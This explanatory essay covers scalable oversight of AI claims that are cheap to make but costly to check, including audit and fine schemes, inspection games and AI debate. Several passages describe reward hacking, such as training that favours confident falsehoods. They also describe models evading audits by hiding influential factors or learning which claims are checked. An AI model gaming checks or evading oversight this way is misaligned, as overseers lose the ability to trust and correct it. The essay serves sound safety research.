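# Overseeing AI when checking a claim costs far more than making it

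## What does it mean for checking to cost more than making?

AI companies train their systems partly by judging their work and rewarding what passes. The judges are people or weaker AI models, and the method works as long as they can tell good work from bad at an affordable price. Scalable oversight is the problem of keeping that judgment reliable as AI systems take on harder tasks. One part of the problem concerns claims that an AI can make in minutes or hours but that nobody can check nearly as quickly.

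A large example comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had broken the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

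The manuscripts were cheap to make. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates, very roughly, that this computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result.

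On 7 October the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that, as far as he could tell, humans had understood almost none of the proofs. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is even to approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. Even Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career, found the manuscript impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask another model to piece together two of the paper's central claims from passages all over the text.

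Some of the papers also depend on one another. The model wrote a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this proof relies on two other new papers in the same release, so a reader who wants to be sure of it has to work through all three. If a specialist at $100 an hour needed two 40-hour weeks to check one result (an invented figure, and probably too low for some of these papers), the check would cost $8,000, or between eight and eighty times the estimated cost of making the result.

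According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. OpenAI had cautioned in its release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

### Expensive, late and disputed verdicts

Three terms help in comparing such cases. The *prover* is the AI that makes a claim and earns a reward based on how someone judges that claim. The *overseer*, which many papers call the "verifier" or "judge", is the person or weaker model that decides the reward on a limited budget. The *ground truth* is the correct verdict on the claim, whether or not anyone has the resources to find it.

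A mathematical proof is already valid or invalid when it is written, and experts can usually find out which given enough hours, though their time may be expensive. A forecast can't be checked until later, however much the developer spends. If a prover claims that a new drug will lower deaths from heart disease over the next ten years, nobody can confirm it this year, though the check may be fairly cheap once the ten years are up. In the meantime, the developer has to reward the prover on some other basis or wait.

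Competent people still disagree about some claims after they have spent the money and the years have passed. Jan Leike (2023), in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gave the example of economic policy, saying he did not know whether anyone has a good system for working out which policies are good. An overseer who pays for many expert opinions on such a claim still needs a rule for turning a split among the experts into a reward. A long report on a proposed carbon tax, for example, will contain calculations that take a week to redo, predictions about 2035, and judgments on which economists disagree.

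Showing that a claim is wrong can also take a lot of work, even for someone who knows that it contains a flaw. In the October release, Leech and colleagues counted 14 papers that needed repairs, in addition to the three that OpenAI withdrew, and they call this normal for frontier mathematics. So an error in a proof does not show that the theorem is false, or even that the proof can't be repaired, and finding out takes more mathematics. In other cases, the overseer knows that there is an error but not where it is. If the totals in a large financial model don't balance, some entry is wrong, and finding it may mean checking thousands of entries.

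Software has a version of the same trouble. Leike discussed a large program in which the only way to prove that a bug exists is to write a complicated test case. The overseer must now judge whether the test case is itself correct, and may need a second AI assistant to look for mistakes in the test. A *critic*, meaning an AI that earns its reward by showing that the prover's claim is wrong, can therefore be right about a flaw and still fail to demonstrate it within the overseer's budget. (Sometimes no critic can find the flaw at all, which is worse.)

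### Is checking easier than making?

All this is hard to reconcile with the common belief that checking work is generally easier than producing it, which underlies much of the optimism about scalable oversight.

The formal case for expecting checking to be easier than making comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Filling in a very large Sudoku grid can take a long search, while checking a completed grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. A yes-or-no problem, such as whether a grid can be completed, belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a reasonably short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve outright within such a limit. Most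 theorists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that for some problems checking a certificate is quick but finding the answer is not.

Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when he gave the talk, argued that checking is easier than making well beyond computer science. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can choose between smartphones without being able to build one. A programmer can confirm a bug they would never have noticed once somebody points out the line and the input that triggers it. Leike also reported an experiment in which people who saw a language model's critiques of summaries found more flaws than people working alone. This held for AI summaries, human summaries, and human summaries with a deliberate subtle flaw. He conceded exceptions, mostly in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.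 But he thought the principle held for academic research, including research on AI alignment.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that the formal argument covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check, because that is how NP is defined. So even if P and NP differ, it follows only that checking is easier than making where checking is easy to begin with, which is a much narrower claim than the common belief. Outside NP, checking can be harder than making. His example is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, such as a single line that prints a word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it will halt.

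One reply to Wentworth in the comments was that an overseer does not have to accept whatever turns up. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and gets one that exceeds that height by a millionth of an inch, will have a hard time measuring it but can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a halting program and gets one that halts only if arithmetic contains a contradiction can reject it and ask for a plainer one.

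Other commenters wanted the maker to supply evidence along with the object. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is hard for someone who sees only the result to recognise it as a product of exactly two primes. If the maker also supplies the primes, the checker only has to multiply them and test each for primality. One commenter argued more generally that, for a fixed yes-or-no question, checking can never be harder than making if the overseer chooses what counts as evidence, because the overseer can always run the maker's own procedure and see whether it finds a proof. This argument is sound, but it is less reassuring when the maker is an AI model, because a trained model comes with no guarantee of correctness and running it again may well repeat its mistakes.

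Sending work back also has a price, and two terms from the theory of proofs help to state it. *Completeness* is the property that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. *Soundness* is the property that no dishonest prover can get a false claim accepted, except with small probability. In numbers:

- completeness *c*: for every true claim, an honest prover can make the overseer accept with probability at least *c*;
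- soundness error *s*: for every false claim, and every strategy a prover might use, the overseer accepts with probability at most *s*.

A useful scheme needs *c* close to 1 and *s* close to 0. An overseer who rejects everything has perfect soundness but no completeness. Returning whatever is hard to read partly repeats this mistake. It protects the overseer, but it turns away true claims that have only long or ugly proofs. An overseer who accepted only the October manuscripts that a specialist could follow unaided would have returned the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, even though a computer has checked it.

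Wentworth's own answer focused on the word "every" in the definition of soundness. He argued that halting is hard to check because the checker has to handle every possible input, and an adversary, if there is one, chooses the input. Asking for a plainer program helps only when the overseer can see that the program isn't plain, and an adversary who wants approval will look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't. Honest work gives the overseer an ordinary sample of cases, so the overseer can send back the few odd ones, but adversarial work concentrates on the cases the overseer gets wrong.

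The commenter who had offered the sandpile example agreed that the asymmetry exists. He said it is most familiar in computer security, where an attacker can hide one hole anywhere and the defender has to inspect everything. But he thought that applying the same principle a second time solved the problem. Although it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, it is usually easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out, and other AI systems can point them out. He asked for a counterexample, a real vulnerability that is very hard to confirm even after an expert explains it.

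Wentworth replied that the shortage of such examples proves little, since people would mostly fail to recognise them. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately unreadable code, and at juries, whose unreliability he took as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has exposed a hole in the other's case. The evidence from juries is weak. Another commenter noted that juries can go wrong for several reasons, and thought this one the least likely. Wentworth's point about unrecognised examples is harder to dismiss, but although it could explain why few have been found, it isn't evidence that they exist.

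Confirming that a program has a hole is a different task from confirming that it has none. Optimists seem to find this objection the most awkward, and it came from a reader who accepted that a bug is easy to confirm once someone points it out. An overseer can fix each hole that an AI reports and ask for the next, but the program may still be unsafe when the reports stop. The same holds for a plan that might contain a hidden message. Someone can show the overseer the message if it exists, but nothing comparable would show that there is no message.

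Wentworth is right that no general law makes checking easier than making, but an overseer with a good critic does not need one. The overseer needs false claims to have refutations short enough to read, and needs the critic to find them reliably enough that its finding none is evidence that the claim is true. Pointing out a bug is often a short enough refutation. The critic's reliability is much harder to establish, and the exchange between Wentworth and his readers did not settle it.

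### How verdicts turn into behaviour

An adversary in this sense need not be an AI with a plan to deceive anyone. Ordinary training can produce the same pressure. In *reinforcement learning*, a model receives a task and produces an answer, the overseer scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and answers with below-average scores less likely. The simplest version of the adjustment is

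Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

where θ stands for the weights, π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to task x, r for the reward, b for the average reward on comparable answers, and α for the size of the step. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights to make y more probable. If r exceeds b the weights move that way, and if r falls short they move the other way. The developer repeats this over a great many answers. The ground truth appears nowhere in the formula. A false claim that the overseer approves strengthens the habits behind it exactly as much as a true one would.

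This process can still work when the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, and the overseer approves 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, with errors occurring at random. True claims then earn 0.9 on average and false claims 0.2, so training still favours the truth, though it works more slowly than it would with a perfect overseer. But if false claims with a confident tone and plenty of citations pass 95% of the time, they earn more than true claims, and training pushes the model towards confident, well-cited falsehoods. This is *reward hacking*: gaining reward by exploiting the overseer's errors rather than by doing the work well. The overseer's average accuracy can stay high while this happens, so soundness has to hold against every strategy, not just typical mistakes. Leike expected reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which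 people supply the scores, to start failing at about the point where tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

Theorists often study these situations as games and look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose an overseer approves everything and a prover always tells the truth. If telling the truth takes more effort than making something up, the prover gains by making things up instead, so these strategies are not an equilibrium. A proof that honesty is an equilibrium shows that an honest prover has nothing to gain by becoming dishonest. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces an honest prover.

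The same literature measures the resources an overseer uses by counting queries. An *oracle* is a source of answers, such as human judgment or a laboratory test, that takes resources to consult and that the overseer cannot look inside. A *query* is one question to the oracle, or one piece of a transcript that the overseer reads. A scheme that settles a claim with ten queries, where a full check takes ten thousand, uses a thousandth of the resources by this measure, provided the oracle's answers are good.

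### A report of 1,000 claims

To compare oversight schemes, suppose an AI writes a report containing 1,000 claims, each about what a published study found. Each claim costs $1 to make and $200 to check, because checking takes a specialist two hours at $100 an hour. The report costs $1,000 to produce and would cost $200,000 to check in full. The overseer has $10,000, enough to check 50 claims, or 5% of them.

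If the overseer picks the 50 at random, each false claim has a 1 in 20 chance of being checked. If the report contains ten false claims, the overseer has about a 40% chance of finding at least one, and finds half a false claim on average. This is close to useless for cleaning up the report. The checks do more if the prospect of being checked changes what the prover writes, and that depends on the reward the overseer gives for claims that pass, claims that fail, and the 950 that nobody checks.

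The example assumes that a $200 check always returns the ground truth, that it does so immediately, and that each claim is right or wrong independently of the others. The October manuscripts violate the last assumption, since one sign error invalidated three papers. Forecasts can't be checked immediately, and a check can't be relied on to return the ground truth for claims on which specialists disagree.

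## How often must claims be audited for honesty to pay?

An *audit* is a full check of a claim that the overseer picks at random from many. Whether 50 audits can keep a prover honest about the other 950 claims in the report depends mostly on how much the prover loses when an audit exposes a false claim.

### How large the fine must be

Suppose an accepted claim earns the prover 1, and the overseer accepts every claim that no audit contradicts. Honest work costs the prover *c*, in effort or computing, and always yields a true claim. Making something up costs nothing. The overseer audits each claim with probability *p*, and a prover whose false claim fails an audit gets no reward and pays a fine *F*. An honest prover then ends up with 1 − c per claim. A dishonest one gains 1 with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p, which averages

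(1 − p) − pF = 1 − p(1 + F).

Honesty pays when 1 − c is at least this large, which simplifies to

p(1 + F) ≥ c.

In the example of the 1,000-claim report, p is 0.05. If honest work uses up half the reward, so that c = 0.5, then 1 + F must be at least 10 and the fine at least 9. The overseer can trade audits against fines along this line:

| Share of claims audited | Cost of audits at $200 each | Smallest fine that deters, if c = 0.5 |
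|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100,000 | 0 |
| 20% | $40,000 | 1.5 |
| 5% | $10,000 | 9 |
| 1% | $2,000 | 49 |
| 0.1% | $200 | 499 |

The economics of crime explains why the bottom row looks attractive. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people break the law when the expected benefit exceeds what they could get by spending the same time on something else. If offenders care only about their average outcome, deterrence depends only on the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the fine. Catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and give them enormous fines. Becker did not think real offenders cared only about the average. He cited crime statistics suggesting that they respond more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment, which in his theory means that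 they prefer risk.

The fine also has to grow when guesses are often right. If a guess is true with probability *g*, auditing catches the guesser with probability only p(1 − g), and the condition becomes p(1 − g)(1 + F) ≥ c. If a prover can guess right 90% of the time without doing the work, the fine in the example rises from 9 to 99. Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, studied this problem in projects such as SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio-telescope data for signs of alien life. A volunteer who always reports "no aliens" will almost never be wrong, and someone released a version of the software that did no computing and returned bogus results. They proposed requiring a short fingerprint of every intermediate step, which a guesser cannot produce. This works when the overseer prescribes the exact computation, but there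 is no prescribed computation for reading a study and reporting what it found.

Belenkiy and colleagues also recommend a fine of at least (1 − p)/p times the reward, where p is the probability of getting caught. At p = 0.05 the fine is 19 times the reward, more than the 9 in the table, because their rule makes cheating unprofitable however much honest work costs. They worried about fines this large because a contractor needs enough credit to pay them. An AI in training can't go bankrupt, but large fines cause a different problem in training.

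A related branch of economics, costly state verification, studies cases where one party must pay to learn something the other already knows. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) describes Robert Townsend's 1979 model as one in which a planner can buy audits before deciding who receives what. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png built on that model in 1989 and showed that random audits generally work better than a fixed rule about which reports to check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) adds a hard limit on the number of audits and lets the overseer set a separate audit probability for each kind of report, so the overseer can audit more often where lying is most tempting.

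Basing audits on what a model reports can backfire, though. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers a language model that states how much each factor influenced its answer, and an overseer who audits each factor in proportion to its stated importance. A model can escape these audits by listing no factor as important, so the rule rewards it for not disclosing what influenced it. The paper proposes a minimum audit rate that does not depend on what the model reports.

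### What a random sample finds

The threat of an audit doesn't prevent honest mistakes or change a report that has already been written. In those cases, audits help only by finding errors.

If 20 of the 1,000 claims are false, each has a 95% chance of being left out of a sample of 50. The chance that the sample misses all 20 is about 0.95^20, or 36%, so the overseer finds at least one about 64% of the time. Raising this to 95% takes about 140 checks, which cost $28,000. If the report contains a single false claim, and the conclusion depends on it, 50 checks find it only 5% of the time. To find it 95% of the time, the overseer would need 950 checks.

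A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a report has 55 false claims, 50 random checks will miss all of them about one time in twenty.

Spot checks therefore work well for a survey whose conclusion would hold despite a few wrong entries (a *robust computation*, in the theory's terms), but poorly for a proof. An overseer who sampled a twentieth of the lines in the October manuscripts would most likely have missed the sign error.

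### Training on audited claims

Deterrence in Becker's sense requires a prover that weighs the risk of an audit, but training rewards shape a model whether or not it knows that audits exist. The overseer can therefore also give no reward for unaudited claims.

Let r be the reward a claim would earn if fully checked, and let p be the probability that the overseer audits it. The overseer pays r/p for an audited claim and 0 for any other. The average payment is p × r/p = r, which is what the prover would receive if the overseer checked everything. No fine is necessary, because a false claim earns 0 whether or not it is audited.

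The price is noise. A claim that is always worth 1 now earns 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. The average of the squared payment is 1/p, and subtracting the square of the average payment leaves a variance of

1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p,

or 19 at p = 0.05. In other words, one true claim in twenty earns 20 and the other nineteen earn nothing. The model needs many more examples before this luck averages out.

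Weighting by audit probability makes the rewards for true claims noisy, and heavy fines only move that noise to the rewards for false claims. If unaudited claims earn 1, a fine of 19 brings the average reward for a false claim down to 0, and the variance of that reward is again 19.

The overseer can avoid some of the noise by subtracting the average reward b before applying the weighting, so that an audited claim counts for (r − b)/p and an unaudited one for 0. A claim that is always worth 1 then adds no noise, since r and b are equal. The remaining noise depends mainly on the number of audits, so the model learns about as much from 50 audited claims in a batch of 1,000 as from 50 in a batch of 50. Random audits therefore let a developer train on the work the model does in actual use without checking all of it, but they don't increase how much the model learns from each hour of an expert's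 time.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested the tradeoff between audits and fines in real training runs. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters against a small reward model, an AI that scores answers and has weaknesses that training can exploit. In an audit, the score of two stronger reward models replaced the small reward model's score, and the model in training incurred a fine in proportion to how far the small reward model had overscored the answer, beyond a set tolerance. They kept the product of audit probability and fine rate at 1, with settings ranging from auditing 2% of answers at a fine rate of 50 to auditing 20% at a fine rate of 5.

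Mixes of audit rate and fine size with the same product did not work equally well. Other AI models compared the trained model's final answers with those it gave before this training. The model won 66.6% of these comparisons when trained without audits, 67.2% with rare, heavy fines, and 71.4% with frequent, mild ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because with rare audits a few heavily fined answers dominated each adjustment of the model. Fines still helped, since auditing 5% of answers gave a win rate of 68.0% without a fine and about 71% with one.

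They also tried auditing answers on which two weaker reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. For the same number of audits, this worked about as well as choosing answers at random. But the model's answers shifted towards ones the two reward models disagreed on more, and the share that triggered an audit rose from 5% to 8.2%. Answers also bunched slightly just below the threshold, as taxpayers bunch below the income at which a higher rate starts, though this could have been chance. The models were small, each mix had only three runs, and the audits used better reward models rather than the ground truth. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to distrust the bottom row of the table.

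Fines and weighting both fail if the prover can tell in advance which claims the overseer will audit, since it can then be honest only on those. *Blindfold* (2026) credits Joshua Gans and Richard Holden with formalizing the point that random oversight deters a self-interested agent only if the agent cannot learn what will be checked before it acts.

### When good average behaviour is enough

Training corrects a model after it has acted. If 5% of actions are audited, a disastrous action has a 95% chance of going unexamined, and an audit a week later may be too late to help. In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when this is tolerable. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so the developer cares only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

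Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make, T the total number of decisions, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can retrain on the results. The goal is that the total loss, compared with a model that always acts as it should, grows no faster than

ρ k √T.

The loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps running, because √T grows more slowly than T. Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and the delay is 100 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the formula allows a loss of $10,000 over the first 10,000 decisions, as much as if every one cost the full $1. Over a million decisions it allows $100,000, or ten cents each. But if a single decision can cost $1 million, the allowed loss falls to ten cents per decision only after a billion billion decisions.

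Theorems guarantee losses of this form for simple learning problems called convex problems. Neural networks aren't convex, but Christiano argues informally that they should do about as well. He also assumes a perfect objective, which for an overseer means audits that return the right verdict. Without correct verdicts, low stakes are no protection. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that nothing big can change quickly, but things still go wrong through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

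A report on 1,000 published studies is probably a low-stakes task, provided that no decision depends on any single entry. But if an AI agent can delete a company's records, its developer has to check every such action before it happens, and random audits can at most cover the rest of the agent's work.

### How much to spend on each check

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks that discussions of scalable oversight focus too much on actions that no human could ever understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that the more central case is an AI that takes many actions, any one of which people could understand if they spent long enough on it. A developer won't spend its whole budget on one action, so it has to decide how much to spend on each, and that amount determines how subtle a problem it can detect. An oversight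 method is therefore worth having if it produces better judgments for the same money, even if it never reveals anything that a patient expert would have missed.

On this view, the number of checks and their quality compete for the same budget. Developers now train on many cheap labels (verdicts or preferences that feed into the reward). Shlegeris suggests, while leaving the question open, that if larger models learn more from each example, the best plan for powerful models may be to buy far fewer labels and spend far more on each. One reader replied with an experiment in which larger reinforcement-learning models needed fewer examples, though it involved several agents learning together. Shlegeris also treats late labels as a separate problem from scarce ones, because delay harms training even when labels are plentiful. Late labels correspond to a large k in Christiano's formula.

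The overseer's $10,000 buys either 50 two-hour checks or 500 twelve-minute checks. Suppose a twelve-minute check exposes a false claim 30% of the time (an invented figure) and never marks a true one as false. A false claim then has a 15% chance of being exposed, compared with 5% under two-hour checks. By the deterrence condition, the fine needed to deter it falls from 9 to about 2.3. Short checks deter false claims better than long ones as long as they expose more than one in ten of the false claims they examine.

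This calculation assumes that short checks miss errors at random. If the prover learns during training which falsehoods survive a twelve-minute reading, the exposure rate for those falls to zero, and no fine will deter them. The overseer needs to keep doing some two-hour checks to find out whether this has happened.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested very small audits on two AI agents, both running on the language model GPT-4.1. One agent, the trader, proposed a trade and could attach a sentence or two of explanation and four claims that a program could check: the purpose of the trade, whether its risk was within the limit, whether its exposure to price movements was within bounds, and how confident the trader was. The other agent, the risk manager, approved or rejected the trade. The trader gained V if the trade was approved and lost L if it failed an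 audit. The researchers varied how often the risk manager audited and how many of the four claims each audit covered, and ran each setting for 200 trades with each of five random seeds.

When 30% of proposals were audited and each audit checked one randomly chosen claim, 0.6% of approved trades broke the rules. The rate was 1.2% when each audit checked two claims and 1.0% when it checked all four. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the prospect of a small random check disciplined the trader about as well as a full audit.

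Bańka and Chudziak's own version of the deterrence condition makes this hard to believe. Ignoring small differences in the cost of writing, it implies that lying is no longer worthwhile once the probability of detection reaches V/(V + L). In the baseline, V was 1 and L was 2, so the threshold was one in three, which auditing 30% of proposals cannot reach. When they doubled V and halved L, the threshold rose to two in three, yet only 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules. The one-claim audits almost never failed a proposal, whereas 26% of the four-claim audits did. When the trader attached claims that nobody audited, bad approvals still stayed below 1%. Bańka and Chudziak do report that a strongly tempted trader deceives more without audits, but all their figures for that trader come from runs with a 30% audit rate.

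The low rates therefore probably result more from GPT-4.1's usual behaviour and the approval rules than from any threat. Nobody trained the trader on its payoffs, so the experiment could not show what it would have learned to get away with. Attaching claims made a much bigger difference than auditing them. For borderline trades, the approval rate rose from 9% or less without claims to more than 96% with them. But the experimenters had made every borderline trade permissible, and the risk manager's rules rejected most trades that came without claims, so the set-up guaranteed much of this gap.

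### When the overseer stops looking

An overseer who pays for checks and never finds an error has a reason to stop checking. Economists call this an inspection game. Suppose a check costs $200 and catching a false claim is worth $2,000 to the overseer. Checking then pays only if more than 10% of claims are false. If the prover is always honest, the overseer gains by stopping audits, but then the prover gains by making things up, and audits become worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, the prover lies 10% of the time and the overseer audits with probability c/(1 + F), which makes honesty and lying equally profitable for the prover. Here c is the prover's cost of being honest and F is the penalty for a caught lie, both as multiples of the payment for an accepted claim.

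In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse this game for one AI model that solves problems and another that audits the solutions. In their equilibrium, raising the fine from 9 to 49 in the example with c = 0.5 cuts the audit rate from 5% to 1% but leaves the share of false claims at 10%, because that share depends only on what the overseer gains and loses by checking. They add that training will not generally settle at this equilibrium, so they had a controller keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. On programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, this reduced the rate of hallucinated solutions by 52% compared with the best alternative they tried.

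A developer can escape the game by committing to an audit rate in advance and letting a random number generator pick the claims. But a fixed rate does not guarantee careful reading, because a person or model still has to do each audit, and that checker faces the same temptation as the overseer.

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this temptation the *verifier's dilemma*. They were writing about cryptocurrencies, in which computers called miners race to add the next block of transactions to a shared record. Each miner should first check the blocks that others have added, but checking earns it nothing. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) explains that checking also slows the miner down in the race, so it may do better to skip the check.

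Designing payments that keep checkers honest is difficult. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) faced this problem in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* when they designed TrueBit, a system in which strangers carry out computations for one another. Paying for every check encourages people to say they have checked, whether or not they have, but paying for every error found encourages real checking only while there are errors to find, and there will be very few if the system works. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) similarly finds that its basic scheme cannot keep the checkers of AI training runs honest as long as the reward for catching a cheat is capped.

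TrueBit's solution is to plant errors. It occasionally requires a participant to submit a wrong answer and pays a large prize to whoever catches it. If the overseer of the 1,000-claim report made one claim in 20 a known falsehood, a diligent checker would find one about every 20 checks. A $4,000 prize for each one would cover the cost of those checks, even if the prover never lied. The overseer could also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors a checker misses. Someone who catches 40 out of 50 planted errors probably misses about a fifth of the real errors of the same kind.

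Teutsch and Reitwießner call the prizes the "Achilles' heel" of their system, because people will look for ways to spot planted errors without doing the checks. The timing of the planted errors has to look random, and participants must have no reason to reveal that an error was planted. Planting errors also requires someone trustworthy who knows the right answers. *It Takes Two* (2024) points out that if there is no such person and the checkers may be malicious, their reports need checking too, and the system may have to pay them according to how well their reports agree.

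Belenkiy and colleagues proposed reducing central checks by giving the same job to several contractors, checking only when their answers differ, and paying a bounty to a contractor who exposes another's error. This fails when all the contractors give the same wrong answer, which is a serious worry for AI systems because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Planted errors have a similar weakness. They keep a checker alert to the kinds of error the overseer thought to plant, but a prover that has learned from thousands of rewards which falsehoods get past the checker will produce other kinds. The overseer can't plant those without already knowing what to look for.

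## How can a debate between two AIs reduce a long check to a short one?

An overseer who audits claims at random spends most of the budget confirming true ones, and will usually miss a single false claim in the 1,000-claim report. But if a second AI reads the report and points out the false claim, the overseer can confirm the error with one $200 check. Debate sets two AIs against each other so that one of them gains by pointing out the false claim.

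### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs to compete in a game. Two AIs see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Neither has to lie, and both may give the same answer. To save human time, developers can train another model to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, they can use an AI's answer without holding a debate.

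In one example, someone asks where to go on vacation. One AI answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI has no reply it expects to change the person's mind. If the first AI switches to Hawaii, it loses because it has stopped defending Alaska.

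This exchange about Alaska and Bali follows a single branch of the enormous tree of possible arguments and replies. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can't judge a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals. That score is evidence about the moves.

The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test in each setting. They ran one small test with images of handwritten digits. Two search programs saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. When the six pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the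 liar had to name its digit in advance. The honest program won only 74.4% of the time if the liar could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, because the liar was then not tied to one claim.

### Splitting a dispute in half

When an argument is long because each step depends on the one before, the AIs need a way to skip most of the steps. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose a prover says there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576 (2^20), when there are 82,025. The prover must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two figures must add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong, and the critic says which. The prover then splits that half the same way. After 20 splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the overseer tests whether it is prime. The overseer has done 20 additions and one test instead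 of about a million tests.

The general theorem is that debate can decide any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. It includes all of NP, and also questions such as who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly. The proof is short because debates and PSPACE problems have the same form. The answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

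∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where H is the overseer's quick procedure for judging the finished debate. In words, the prover has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the critic replies, the prover has a further statement, and so on, until the overseer decides for the prover. With no statements from the AIs, this formula covers only the problems in P. One statement from the prover gives NP. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the formula covers all of PSPACE.

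The theorem assumes an overseer whose procedure H is correct, and two AIs that have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the prime game, an honest prover must know the exact count for any disputed range, and the theorem leaves out the computation needed to find it. If the range went up to 2^1000 instead of 2^20, the overseer's check would still be easy, but no prover could compute the counts it needs. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" for this reason.

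Training also has to produce perfect play. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both AIs become honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one starts lying again and wins. An overseer who stops auditing an honest prover creates the same problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has made debate central to its alignment research. Under its plan, a proof can support the claim that the game rewards correct answers when the AIs play it well. The developer must then show separately that training taught them to play well, that they behave the same way in deployment, and that being right most of the time is safe enough.

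### An older use of two provers

Computer scientists studied weak overseers with two competing provers long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) trace the idea to work by Uriel Feige and others that began in 1988. In papers from 2011 and 2013, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum used it for *refereed delegation of computation*, in which a client gives the same job to two servers and assumes only that at least one is honest.

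If the servers agree, the client accepts their answer. If they disagree, the client repeatedly halves the part of their records in dispute until it finds a single step on which they differ, and then runs that step itself (*Specular*, 2022). At each stage the servers send short fingerprints of their intermediate results, which they can't alter afterwards. One of the 2013 protocols is now in commercial use, with payments that give the competing parties a reason to tell the truth.

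These protocols need a completely specified computation with no randomness. Irving and colleagues met the same restriction when they considered simulations with random noise. A dishonest prover could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result would almost never happen. Splitting the simulation in half would not expose this, because no single step is wrong.

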